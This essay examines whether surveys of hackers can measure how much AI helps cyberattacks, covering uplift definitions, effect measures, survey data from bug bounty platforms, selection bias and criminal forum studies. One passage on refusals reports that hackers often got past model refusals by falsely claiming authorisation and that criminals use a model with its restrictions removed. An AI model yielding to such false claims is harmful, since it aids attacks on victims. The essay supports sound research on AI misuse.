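# Can surveys of hackers measure how much AI helps cyberattacks?

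## What AI uplift means and what a measurement of it needs

AI uplift is the difference that access to artificial intelligence makes to what a person can achieve. In cybersecurity, that person is usually an attacker trying to break into a computer system to steal data, demand money or stop the system from working. AI developers and governments want to know how large the difference is because many of them have committed to adding safeguards, or to stopping, once a model passes a stated level of danger, called a risk threshold. Experiments that measure uplift take months and are expensive, while a survey of hackers needs only a questionnaire.

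The share of hackers who say in a survey that AI helps them doesn't show how much more dangerous AI has made them, because it doesn't measure how much AI helps each one. The share could be 90% whether those hackers each saved ten minutes a day or each broke into twice as many systems as before.

### The missing half of the comparison

Take one person and one task. Uplift is the outcome that person reaches with AI minus the outcome the same person would have reached without it. Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes and write them Y(1), with the help, and Y(0), without it:

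uplift = Y(1) − Y(0)

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 specialists who run experiments of this kind, calls the usual name, "uplift study", a misnomer because the difference may not be a gain. For example, a beginner can lose a whole afternoon to a model's confident wrong answer.

If a hacker breaks into a server with AI on Tuesday, nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI. Having the hacker try again unaided on Wednesday proves little, because by then the hacker knows the way in. So every method of measuring uplift has to estimate the outcome that didn't happen.

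A self-report survey asks people about their own work instead of observing it. To measure uplift, it asks a counterfactual question, such as how long a job would have taken without AI, and respondents have to imagine the answer. A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. The two groups should then be alike in everything else, so the group without AI shows roughly what the other group would have done unaided. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), from a handbook for medical reviewers, describes the crossover trial, in which each participant works under both conditions in random order and acts as their own control. A crossover trial of hacking needs a fresh target each time, and the targets have to be equally hard.

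In an invented trial, 100 novices, people with little or no experience of attacking computers, try to break into a practice server with only a web search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 novices also get an AI model, and 28 succeed. The average uplift is 18 successes per hundred people, but the trial doesn't show which individuals gained. The results would be the same if the AI helped 18 people who would have failed without it and hurt nobody, or if it helped 28 such people but gave bad advice that made the 10 who would have succeeded alone fail.

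### Four choices behind any figure

Organisations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, researchers at the research institute RAND count any rise in human performance that comes from AI access as uplift. The British government's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harm by bad actors. OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, which leaves out the human. A measurement of uplift is usable only if its producer has specified who gets the help, what task they are doing, what the result is compared with, and which outcome is measured.

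"Who" covers a wide range of attackers. A legal hacker attacks systems with their owners' permission, for instance as a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, or as a bug bounty hunter, who collects rewards for reporting flaws. A criminal attacker has no permission. State teams are at the far end of the range, with money, staff and patience. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-step scale of operations, from amateur attempts by hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. There is no reason to expect the same uplift at every step. A model can help a beginner by supplying a command that an expert types from memory. It can also read a huge body of code for an expert who knows what to look for, which a beginner might not know to ask for. Skill with AI matters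 too. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in someone who had never used AI, and possibly more in the same person six months later.

The task matters because real attacks are attack chains, sequences of steps from first access to final goal in which one failure can end the whole attempt. Suppose an attacker's chances on four independent steps are 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%. The whole attack then succeeds 3.6% of the time. An AI model that makes the three easy steps certain raises this to 5%, while one that only doubles the chance on the hard step raises it to 7.3%. A hacker could truthfully report help with three of the four steps in the first case and only one in the second, even though the second model would be more dangerous. A finding of no uplift on one route into a system also doesn't rule out uplift on other routes, a caution that came up in the interviews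 by Paskov and colleagues.

Uplift also depends on the alternative that AI is compared with. The AI Safety Institute (2024) compared it with "existing tools such as internet search" in its uplift tests. That was a natural choice at the time, but it is now harder to keep AI out of the comparison because ordinary software includes it. Even before coding assistants arrived, programmers had tools that completed lines for them. For a developer deciding whether to release a new model, the fairest comparison may be with the models that attackers already have. If the novices in the invented trial would reach 25% with an older, free model, the new one adds 18 points over web search and 3 points over the older model, and these figures are both correct but support very different decisions.

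The last element is the outcome, which might be success, speed or scale (how many targets one person can handle). A gain in one can't be converted into a gain in another. In a survey of technical workers in early 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked separately about speed and value. For value, it asked, for example, how long it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Speed and value can differ when AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a hacker used to check 5 websites a week by hand and now checks 50 with AI. This week's work would have taken ten weeks without AI, so the hacker could accurately report being ten times faster. But the hacker would never have bothered with the other 45 sites without AI, and they may hold nothing worth finding, so the value of the work may have risen much less.

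A trial that RAND ran for the British institute includes all four choices in its design. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people in different skill tiers, set them three attack chains, gave AI tools to only half of them, and recorded who finished and how fast. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template sentence for reporting such work, with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the period. A claim that can't fill these blanks probably goes beyond its evidence, and "Most hackers say AI helps them" fills almost none of them.

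### Three ways to state one effect

Even with all four choices fixed, researchers can report the same result as three different numbers. In the invented trial, the success rate rises from 10% to 28%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if AI makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 28% − 10% | 18 percentage points | 0 |
| Ratio | 28% ÷ 10% | 2.8 times | 1 |
| Odds ratio | (28 ÷ 72) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 3.5 | 1 |

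The difference is the easiest to picture, since it means that 18 more people in every hundred get in. The ratio compares the two success rates. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures, and it causes most of the confusion because readers mistake it for the ratio of success rates. The odds ratio of 3.5 in this trial does not mean that people became 3.5 times as likely to succeed. The two measures are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a medical example in which survival rises from 70% to 85%, which is a ratio of 1.2 but an odds ratio of 2.4.

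Ratios can mislead too, because they don't show the absolute size of a change. As *What's the Risk* points out, a doubling can mean a move from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 45% to 90%. Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In the invented trial, success rises from 10% to 28% and failure falls from 90% to 72%, so it is accurate to say either that AI nearly triples success or that it cuts failure by a fifth.

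Some researchers still prefer the ratio for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. When the unaided figure is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has made possible something that was impossible before. This is sensible, but in small samples the ratio can become infinite by chance. If none of 20 people succeed without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite because of a single person. It is safest to report both an absolute and a relative figure, as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends for yes-or-no outcomes.

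### From one attacker's gain to harm

An attacker who succeeds more often does more harm only if the attacker actually attacks something, and the total depends on how many others do the same. Murray and colleagues split the expected harm from a given type of attack into four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

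In an invented example, 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. That makes 100 successes and $2 million of damage. If AI raises the success rate to 28% and changes nothing else, damage rises to $5.6 million. If AI also doubles the number of attempts per criminal and draws in 50 more criminals who do just as well, damage reaches $16.8 million, which is 8.4 times the starting figure even though no single factor has tripled.

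The factors also affect each other. Suppose the original hundred improve from 10% to 15%, while another hundred people, who would never have tried without AI, join in and succeed 2% of the time. With one attempt each, successes rise from 10 to 17, but the average success rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. Anyone who watched only that rate would conclude that attackers were getting worse. The rate can also fall when AI encourages criminals to attack larger, better-defended companies, even though each success then causes larger losses. Murray and colleagues separate these effects into efficacy uplift (a better chance per attack), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (bigger victims).

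A gain in ability may also leave the other factors unchanged. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's abilities are a poor guide to risk unless we also know how readily attackers adopt the model and how much damage follows. Their example is phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people out of passwords or money. AI writes fluent messages cheaply, but writing is a small part of an operation that also needs infrastructure and expertise. Criminals may not even want fluent messages. The paper cites an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

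### Which evidence bears on which factor

Incident records are reports that police forces, security companies and AI developers compile about real attacks. They cover actual criminals and losses, so they are the natural source for the number of attacks and the damage per successful attack. But there are no records of the same year without AI to compare them with. Investigators also often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and undetected attacks leave no record.

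Capture-the-flag tests give evidence about the chance of success. In these exercises, breaking into a prepared target reveals a secret text, the "flag", which proves that the break-in worked. Researchers increasingly give them to AI agents, which are models that run tools and take many steps by themselves. A test of AI alone doesn't strictly measure uplift, because no person takes part. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every study to test people alone, AI alone and people with AI. If the last two score the same, the people added nothing. The difference between testing AI alone and testing people with AI matters less as agents improve, because a novice who can start an agent and leave it running can achieve whatever the agent achieves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human participants directly.

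Randomised trials are the best evidence available on success and speed because they make a proper comparison. They can't show how many people will take up attacking, how often those people will attack or what the victims will lose. Researchers also can't recruit real criminals, so they use students and professionals instead.

Surveys are best at measuring whether hackers have adopted AI and for which parts of their work, which tests and trials don't measure at all. This makes surveys most useful for estimating the number of attempts. They give only respondents' own estimates of the chance of success. METR considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to the other methods, and says their most severe problem is that people have difficulty with complex numerical questions. The answers also depend on who chooses to reply and on what respondents think the sponsor hopes to hear.

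Most of these surveys question legal hackers, whom researchers can find because they have employers, accounts on bug bounty platforms and no reason to hide. Much of their technical work resembles a criminal's, since both look for weak points and try to exploit them. But bug bounty hunters also have to write a clear report for every flaw, a task that AI shortens and criminals don't have. Criminals, meanwhile, have to avoid arrest, turn stolen data into money and perhaps negotiate a ransom. If a legal hacker says that AI has halved their working week, the time saved may come from work that criminals don't do.

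## What hackers have said about AI in surveys

The large surveys of legal hackers mostly ask who uses AI and what people think of it, rather than how much time it saves. Bug bounty platforms run the biggest ones, usually once a year, and tend to lead with a single percentage. How useful that percentage is for measuring uplift depends on the question asked, and the questions fall into five types.

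A use question asks whether people work with AI, or for which tasks. An attitude question asks for a general opinion, such as whether AI is better at hacking than people are. A perceived-benefit question asks whether AI has helped the respondent personally, without asking for a comparison. A forecast question asks about the future. The remaining type, the counterfactual question, is the only one that asks for uplift directly.

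### Three editions of one survey

The longest series on AI comes from Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. Its *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2023) drew on 1,000 responses from hackers on the platform. The main question was "Do hackers use generative AI technologies as part of their hacking workflow?" and 64% said yes, 6% said no, and 30% said no but that they planned to. A larger group, 85%, had used generative AI for something in their lives. The 2024 edition, with almost 1,300 responses, and the 2026 edition, with over 2,000, repeated the workflow question. The newest figures are labeled 2025 because Bugcrowd collected them before 2026.

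| Question | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI for hacking | 64% | 77% | 82% |
| AI raises the value of hacking | 21% (doubtful, see below) | 71% | 74% |
| AI outperforms hackers | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Most common use of AI | Automating tasks | Analysing data | Accelerating learning |

Computer Weekly's *Hackers* correctly reported that 64% of surveyed hackers used AI in their hacking. Some press coverage in 2023 gave the impression that only about half did. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd finds hackers are more skeptical about AI than Silicon Valley investors* (2023) reported that half were using it to automate tasks, which is accurate for that one use.

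Bugcrowd has itself described its results in confusing ways. In the 2023 edition, it says that 94% of hackers "plan to start using AI in the future", a figure that matches the 64% who already used it plus the 30% who planned to. The same edition treats two different questions about AI outperforming hackers as the same question. In 2020, 78% expected hackers to stay ahead of AI for the next ten years, while in 2023, 45% thought AI would never outperform hackers. Bugcrowd concluded that confidence was falling, but someone who expected AI to overtake hackers in fifteen years would have been among the 78% in 2020 and not among the 45% in 2023, without having changed their mind.

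### The jump from 21% to 71%

The most dramatic result in the series, a rise in the share of hackers who believe that AI increases the value of hacking, is probably a layout error. Bugcrowd's press release *71% of Hackers Believe AI Technologies Increase the Value of Hacking* (2024) contrasts the 71% with "only 21% in 2023". In a summary of the 2026 edition, Bugcrowd still called this the "most stark change" of the three years.

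The 2023 edition doesn't support this. Its charts on whether AI outperforms hackers and whether AI can increase the value of hacking have identical results: 21%, 45% and 34%. The text confirms these numbers for the question about outperforming. For the question about value, the text reports that 91% thought AI had already increased the value of hacking or would do so in future, but the chart's figures for those two answers, 21% and 34%, add up to only 55%. Another sign of careless copying on the same page is that one of the answers to the question about outperforming is "No, but I plan to in the future", which only makes sense for the question about use.

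Journalists gave three versions of the result. Computer Weekly reported the 91%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Reveal How They Use Generative AI* reported 55%, apparently from adding up figures in the chart. SiliconANGLE wrote that almost two-thirds of respondents thought AI had already increased the value of hacking, which matches the 64% in Bugcrowd's original press release, *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023).

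If 64% is right, the share rose gradually, from 64% to 71% to 74%, and there was no large change of opinion. The 64% would also be consistent with the 91% if another 27% expected the value to rise later. But 64% is also the share of hackers who used AI, so the press release may contain a mix-up too. It's unclear from the published figures what hackers thought in 2023.

With samples of this size, the remaining change, from 71% to 74%, could have arisen by chance even if both samples were random draws from all hackers, which they weren't. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 80% of Ethical Hackers Now Use AI* described the 74% as "virtually unchanged", which seems right. The rise in use from 77% to 82% is too large to explain by this kind of chance alone.

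### HackerOne, SANS and Wordfence

HackerOne, a rival bug bounty platform, surveyed 1,825 researchers in July and August 2025 for its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025). All of them had submitted at least one valid report of a flaw since June 2024. The survey found that 67% used "AI or automation tools". In its press release, HackerOne (2025) changed this to 70% who "use AI tools". PortSwigger, which sells software for testing websites, kept the figure at 67% but said that these researchers "already use AI".

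The loss of the word "automation" matters more than the rounding. Hackers were running automated scanners long before chatbots existed, and a researcher who uses nothing else could truthfully be among the 67%. So HackerOne's figure isn't comparable with Bugcrowd's, which covers only generative AI, and it can't show that HackerOne's hackers use AI less. ITPro made a similar mistake with an earlier HackerOne survey. Its headline, *Two-thirds of ethical hackers using generative AI in bug hunting*, describes current use, but the 66% in the article are hackers who planned to use AI to write better reports.

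The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed a different population from Bugcrowd's freelance hackers. Of its 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners, 61% reported using AI in red team work, up from 33% a year earlier (SANS Institute, 2026). A red team attacks an organisation with its permission to test the defences. This 28-point rise is much faster than any in Bugcrowd's series, perhaps because companies adopted AI later than freelance hackers did. The same survey found that 95% believed attackers use AI, but this measures only the beliefs of security staff, very few of whom can have watched a criminal at work.

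Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, collects the most specific answers because it asks about AI use for each flaw a researcher reports. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports for which researchers declared some AI help rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking to about 66% by spring 2026. Asking about a particular report leaves less room for vague impressions than asking once a year about a researcher's "workflow". Wordfence pays the same for reports with and without declared AI help, so researchers have no financial reason to misstate their use of AI.

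### How few questions concern uplift

The table groups the main questions from these surveys by type. Rows with several percentages list them from the oldest edition to the newest.

| Type | Asked by | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Bugcrowd | Generative AI in own hacking | 64%, 77%, 82% |
| Use | HackerOne | AI or automation tools in own work | 67% |
| Use | SANS Institute | AI in red team work | 33%, 61% |
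| Use | Wordfence | AI help with the flaw reported | 16%, then about 66% of reports |
| Attitude | Bugcrowd | AI increases the value of hacking | 71%, 74% (2023 unclear) |
| Attitude | Bugcrowd | AI outperforms hackers | 21%, 22%, 27% |
| Attitude | Bugcrowd | AI has made hacking more accessible | 74% |
| Attitude | SANS Institute | Attackers use AI | 95% |
| Perceived benefit | Bugcrowd | AI has changed own approach, at least partly for the better | 83% |
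| Counterfactual gain | HackerOne | Hours a week that HackerOne's AI saves the team | Asked of 99 customers, not of hackers |
| Forecast | Bugcrowd | AI will outperform hackers within five years | 34% |
| Forecast | Bugcrowd | AI will replicate hackers' creativity | 28%, 30% |
| Forecast | HackerOne | Autonomous hacking tools will enhance researchers' work | 66% |

Only one of the thirteen questions is counterfactual. HackerOne put it to the companies that buy its services, and it was about Hai, an AI system that helps those companies handle incoming reports. No hacker in any of these surveys was asked to estimate what they would have found, earned or finished without AI.

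Sorting the questions involves some judgement. Bugcrowd's 2023 question about value covered the whole field, asking whether AI "can" increase the value of "hacking and security research". One could still file it under perceived benefit, since hackers presumably had their own experience in mind, but a hacker could agree for a reason unrelated to AI's help. Companies are installing AI systems that need testing, and more weak systems make hackers more valuable whether or not they use AI themselves. In Bugcrowd's 2024 edition, 93% of respondents thought that companies using AI tools had opened a new way in for attackers.

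The low figures for AI outperforming hackers aren't evidence against uplift either, because a tool can be worse than its user at the whole job and still double the user's output, as a calculator can for an accountant. AI could have given hackers large uplift in 2024 even though only 22% said it outperforms hackers. The 77% who used AI could also have gained no uplift from it.

Bugcrowd asked hackers whether AI had "fundamentally changed" their approach to hacking, and the answers are the closest thing to evidence of a gain. Its headline figure of 86% combines the 51% who called the change positive, the 32% who called it both positive and negative, and the 3% who called it negative. The 83% in the table leaves out the last group. The answers don't show how large the benefit was, or whether hackers worked faster, succeeded more often or simply enjoyed the work more. Bugcrowd (2024) announced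 that "AI is making hackers faster and more accurate", but none of the questions it published measured speed or accuracy.

In its 2026 edition, Bugcrowd asked hackers about the results of working in teams. About 80% agreed that teams are faster, 61% said they find more critical flaws in a team, and 44% reported earning more. Asking the same questions about AI would have produced the most useful survey of AI and hacking so far, even without asking how much faster or how much more. Instead, the chapter on AI relies on quotations from individual hackers, one of whom wrote that AI summaries of scan results save "hours of repetitive work". Among the other 2026 surveys, YesWeHack (2026), from another bug bounty platform, also covers only how hunters perceive the benefits and risks of AI tools. METR's time question to technical workers shows that a survey can ask for a counterfactual comparison,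 whether or not the answers are accurate.

### Which tasks, and what gets in the way

The surveys are more informative about what hackers do with AI. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions of Bugcrowd's survey, the share of hackers using AI to analyse data rose from 48% to 62%, and the share using it to automate tasks rose from 50% to 61%. The share using it to identify vulnerabilities, the central task in hacking, rose only from 36% to 38%. In those years, at least, hackers' use of AI seems to have grown mainly in the routine work around an attack.

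In 2025, HackerOne asked hackers in more detail how they used AI. The most common use was writing reports, at 69%, followed by making a proof of concept (a small demonstration that a flaw can be exploited) at 50% and writing or refining exploit code at 47%. Automated reconnaissance, the search for targets and entry points, was at 32%, and 23% built or used an AI agent. Criminals don't have to write these reports, but about half of the hackers reported using AI for proofs of concept or exploit code, and those skills carry over to crime.

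The 69% who write reports with AI can't be a share of everyone surveyed, because only 67% use AI or automation at all. HackerOne calculated each percentage from the people who answered that question, and researchers who don't use AI probably skipped the one about how they use it. If only the 67% answered it, then about 46% of all respondents wrote reports with AI and about 15% worked with agents.

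Among HackerOne's researchers, 39% named limited access to training or resources as an obstacle, 33% named a lack of practical experience, and 18% named worries about privacy. Their most common answers for where AI tools were weakest were flaws in business logic (58%), such as a shop that refunds an item the customer never paid for, and multi-step exploits (39%). Weakness at multi-step exploits matters for uplift because real attacks are attack chains. These are opinions about the tools of summer 2025, and an annual survey can't keep up with models that change every few months.

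Buyers of security tests also report problems with AI. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reported on a study by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. The study found that the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing had fallen by 20 percentage points. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*, reported that more than three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. Missed flaws are a serious problem for defenders, who need to find all of them, but an attacker may need only one. A tool that disappoints defenders could therefore still be useful to criminals.

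### Whether more use means more uplift

Bugcrowd's use question is the best candidate for a trend, since the wording stayed the same and the rise is clear. Use went from 64% to 82%, which is 28% more users per hundred hackers. It's tempting to conclude that uplift across the profession rose by something similar, but that would require the average gain per user to have stayed the same:

average gain per hacker = share who use AI × average gain per user

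Suppose 64 of 100 hackers used AI in 2023 and each saved 5 hours a week, an average of 3.2 hours across all 100. By 2025, another 18 use AI but save only 1 hour each. The share of hackers using AI has risen by 28%, but the average saving has risen by only 6%, to 3.38 hours. If better models had also raised the original 64 users' saving to 10 hours each, the average would have roughly doubled, to 6.58 hours. In both cases, Bugcrowd would report that 64% used AI in 2023 and 82% in 2025.

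The question also doesn't distinguish between a hacker who asks a chatbot to correct their English and one who leaves an agent running overnight. The share who report using AI can rise by only another 18 points however good the models become, so it may level off just when uplift is growing fastest.

Bugcrowd's surveys include one outcome that can be compared with AI use. The share of hackers who said that, in the past year, they had found a kind of vulnerability new to them rose from 63% in the 2023 edition to 71% in the 2026 edition. AI use rose as well, and this pattern would be expected if AI helped. But the spread of AI products has also created new kinds of vulnerabilities to find, and Bugcrowd didn't ask the hackers whether AI had played any part in what they found.

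Wordfence's figures allow a slightly better test because they are counts of reports. Submissions rose by 453% after October 2025, while the share with AI help rose from 16% to 66%. If both changes covered the same period, every 100 reports at the start became 553. Reports with AI help rose from 16 to about 365, and reports without it more than doubled, from 84 to about 188. Either something besides AI was also bringing in reports, such as new researchers joining, or some researchers used AI and didn't mention it. Submissions also aren't yet confirmed flaws, and Wordfence had to expand its team's effort to check them.

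## Who answers the surveys and who is missing

The surveys described so far cover only the hackers who answered them. If those hackers gain more or less from AI than the rest do, the result is wrong even if every answer is honest. Three groups of missing people can cause this selection effect. Criminals, state operators and would-be attackers who never joined a platform are outside the sampling frame, the list of people a survey can reach. Other hackers get the invitation and ignore it. Others have already left when it is sent, because AI or hacking itself didn't work for them.

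### How each absence shifts the estimate

Among respondents to Bugcrowd's latest survey, 92% were 34 or younger, 66% hacked part time, and 74% gave financial gain as a reason for hacking. The most common countries were India, Bangladesh and Egypt. It's unclear whether criminals and state teams gain more or less from AI than these respondents do. A state team might gain little because it already employs experts, or a lot because its engineers can build AI into their own tools.

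Surveys that recruit through bug bounty platforms also miss would-be attackers, who have little reason to open an account. Some of them have gained enormously because AI lets them break into systems when they never could before, while others asked a chatbot for help, got nowhere and lost interest. Leaving out both groups could make a survey's estimate of how much AI helps either too low or too high.

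The estimate is probably too high because hackers who are excited about AI have more to say about it and so are more likely to answer. This bias should be weaker in a survey like Bugcrowd's, which also covers teamwork, education and motives, than in one presented as a study of AI. But the estimate could also be too low, because the hackers with the largest gains may be too busy to answer or unwilling to give away a profitable method. Selection did lower the estimate in METR's late-2025 experiment with software developers.

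Departures probably push the estimate up too. A hacker who tries AI, dislikes it and stops using it can still answer the survey as a non-user, but a hacker who quits hacking is no longer surveyed. Suppose that 640 of a platform's 1,000 hackers use AI, and that 220 of the other 360 leave because they can't keep up. The share using AI rises from 64% to 82%, the same rise as in Bugcrowd's surveys, although nobody has taken up AI. This is an extreme case, and real platforms also gain new members. Still, only a survey that followed the same people from year to year could show how much of the rise came from hackers changing their habits. Some hackers also leave because they have done well, for instance to start a company, and losing them lowers the estimate.

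There is little direct evidence about people who leave forums. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine communities, most of them devoted to fraud, on the dark web forum Dread. Of 50,761 users, 8.8% wrote 48.4% of all posts and comments, and most of the others posted briefly and didn't come back. A questionnaire posted there today would mostly reach the people who stayed. Nobody knows whether AI had anything to do with why the others left.

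### Calculating the bias

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the error that unequal response causes in an average. Write p for a person's chance of answering and u for that person's uplift:

bias in the mean = Cov(p, u) ÷ mean of p

Cov is the covariance of p and u, which is the mean of p × u minus the product of their means. It is positive when people who gain more are more likely to answer, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when there is no such link. The formula holds because people enter the results in proportion to their chance of answering, so the average u among respondents is roughly the mean of p × u divided by the mean of p. Subtracting the true mean of u leaves the covariance divided by the mean of p.

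In a hypothetical population of 1,000 hackers, AI doubles the output of 300 and raises the output of the other 700 by 10%. The hackers who gain more are also more willing to answer surveys.

| Group | Hackers | Gain from AI | Chance of answering | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 300 | 100% | 20% | 60 |
| Small gain | 700 | 10% | 5% | 35 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 37% on average | 9.5% on average | 95 |

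The true mean gain is 37%. Among the 95 people who answer, all truthfully, the mean is (60 × 100% + 35 × 10%) ÷ 95, or about 67%, which is about 30 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same bias. The mean of p × u is 0.0635 and the product of the means is 0.095 × 0.37, or about 0.0352, so the covariance is about 0.0284. Dividing the covariance by 0.095 gives about 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

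Inviting 100,000 hackers instead of 1,000 would bring in 9,500 answers, and the average would still be 67%. The margin of error would shrink from about 9 points to less than 1, so the survey would look more trustworthy, but its bias would remain. A higher response rate doesn't necessarily help. If reminders doubled both rates, to 40% and 10%, the covariance and the mean of p would both double, so the bias would stay the same. A 5% rate in both groups would give the right average with about half as many answers as the original rates.

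Weighting helps when researchers know how the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the 300 are full-time hackers, the 700 are part-timers, and the platform knows which group each person belongs to. It can count each full-timer's answer 5 times and each part-timer's 20 times, so that the 60 answers represent 300 people and the 35 represent 700. The weighted average is then 37%. But if the groups differ in their enthusiasm for AI, which a platform doesn't record, the platform would have to weight by something else, such as age or country. Those weights wouldn't correct the average if enthusiasts were equally common in every age group and country.

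A better remedy is to pick a small random sample of the people who didn't answer and pursue them, with payment if necessary, until nearly all of them respond. Nothing similar works for criminals outside the sampling frame, because they have no chance of answering and so there are no answers to weight.

### Whether legal hackers can stand in for criminals

Even governments that study attackers tend to use stand-ins for criminals. *ReSCIND Data Sets*, by IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, lists experiments from its programme on attackers' cognitive biases. The participants include red teamers, students, contest players, conference visitors and navy technicians, but no group of criminals.

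The legal hackers who answer surveys have skills similar to those of some criminals. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes a ransomware group, a gang that locks companies' files and demands payment. The group advertised for penetration testers on underground forums and uses many of the same tools as legal red teams. Much other online crime requires different skills. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that technical skill matters little to ordinary cybercriminals, who run ready-made scripts and need to be good at administration, handling customers and cashing out. Legal hackers can't report how much AI helps with that work because they don't do it.

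Legal hackers often have better tools than criminals. According to Sophos' *AI in the underground*, defenders typically have commercial products, engineers to support them and money to experiment, while poorer criminals look for cheap access. That probably describes a company's red team better than a part-time bug bounty hunter. Criminals also trade in AI accounts. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a seller who offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each.

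Refusals probably delay criminals more than penetration testers. Developers train their models to refuse criminal requests, and a penetration tester can truthfully reply that the client has given permission, though criminals can falsely claim the same. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers prompt histories that hackers accidentally exposed online, in which a claim of authorisation often overcame a refusal. But from late 2024, the forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied complained that ways around the restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. These accounts may describe different people, since the exposed histories come from hackers who were already running coding agents, while the forums are full of beginners. Criminals can also avoid refusals entirely by using a modified model. One member of The Gentlemen recommended a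 version of the Chinese model Qwen with its restrictions removed.

Criminals can tolerate more failures than legal hackers, because a thief may not care whose system he breaks into. Axios describes a French-speaking hacker of modest skill who used AI to build a tool that scanned 9,180 machines and stole passwords or code from 54 systems. A success rate of 0.6% would be useless to a penetration tester with one client, but it was enough for this thief. Unreliable AI could therefore help criminals more than legal hackers' answers suggest. Failure is still risky for criminals, because a clumsy attack can alert the victim or the police. Dupont and colleagues quote a forum user who advised others to treat every new chat with an AI model as a summons to the police station.

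Some of these differences make AI's uplift larger for criminals than for legal hackers, and others make it smaller, so no fixed correction can convert a legal hacker's uplift into a criminal's. Legal hackers are a reasonable substitute for criminals when measuring uplift on the technical part of a break-in, but a bad one for fraud.

### What criminals write on forums

Surveys rarely reach criminals, so the closest substitute for a self-report is what criminals write to each other. In the largest study of this kind, Hughes and colleagues used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads that matched AI-related search terms and started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000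 further discussions.

Skilled forum members used chatbots in place of web searches and cheat sheets, mostly for ordinary programming and often for legal jobs or hobbies. Novices found AI of little use and did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. AI made the most difference to spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. When the researchers extended the data to July 2026, they found that Anthropic's Claude had become a common coding tool on the forums. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful with AI, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it.

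The researchers also found a selection effect in their own sampling. They used a language model to pick out threads about coding with AI, and drew random samples as well. The model's selection was more detailed and more obviously relevant, but they judged that it would have been "wholly misleading" by itself, because forum members more often used AI for other things.

Dupont and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a smaller collection that included invitation-only forums. Their search returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and they kept 163, which had 1,661 contributors across 21 forums. They found that most criminals were still only curious about AI or experimenting with it, and that AI looked more promising for fraud than for writing malware. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, a forum review from January 2025, also found widespread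 scepticism. Interest may have grown since then, as Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since January 2026.

Counting mentions of AI is a weaker method because people can use a tool every day without writing about it. Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in only 0.40% of posts on Dread, but their data begin in 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT was released.

### Advertising, boasting and concealment

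Sellers have the clearest reason to exaggerate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* describes sellers who claim that their AI kits can run phishing campaigns, develop malware and act inside a compromised network. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, and only six came up more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots under a new name. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a post in which the apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was only ChatGPT without restrictions. Such advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they provide almost no evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

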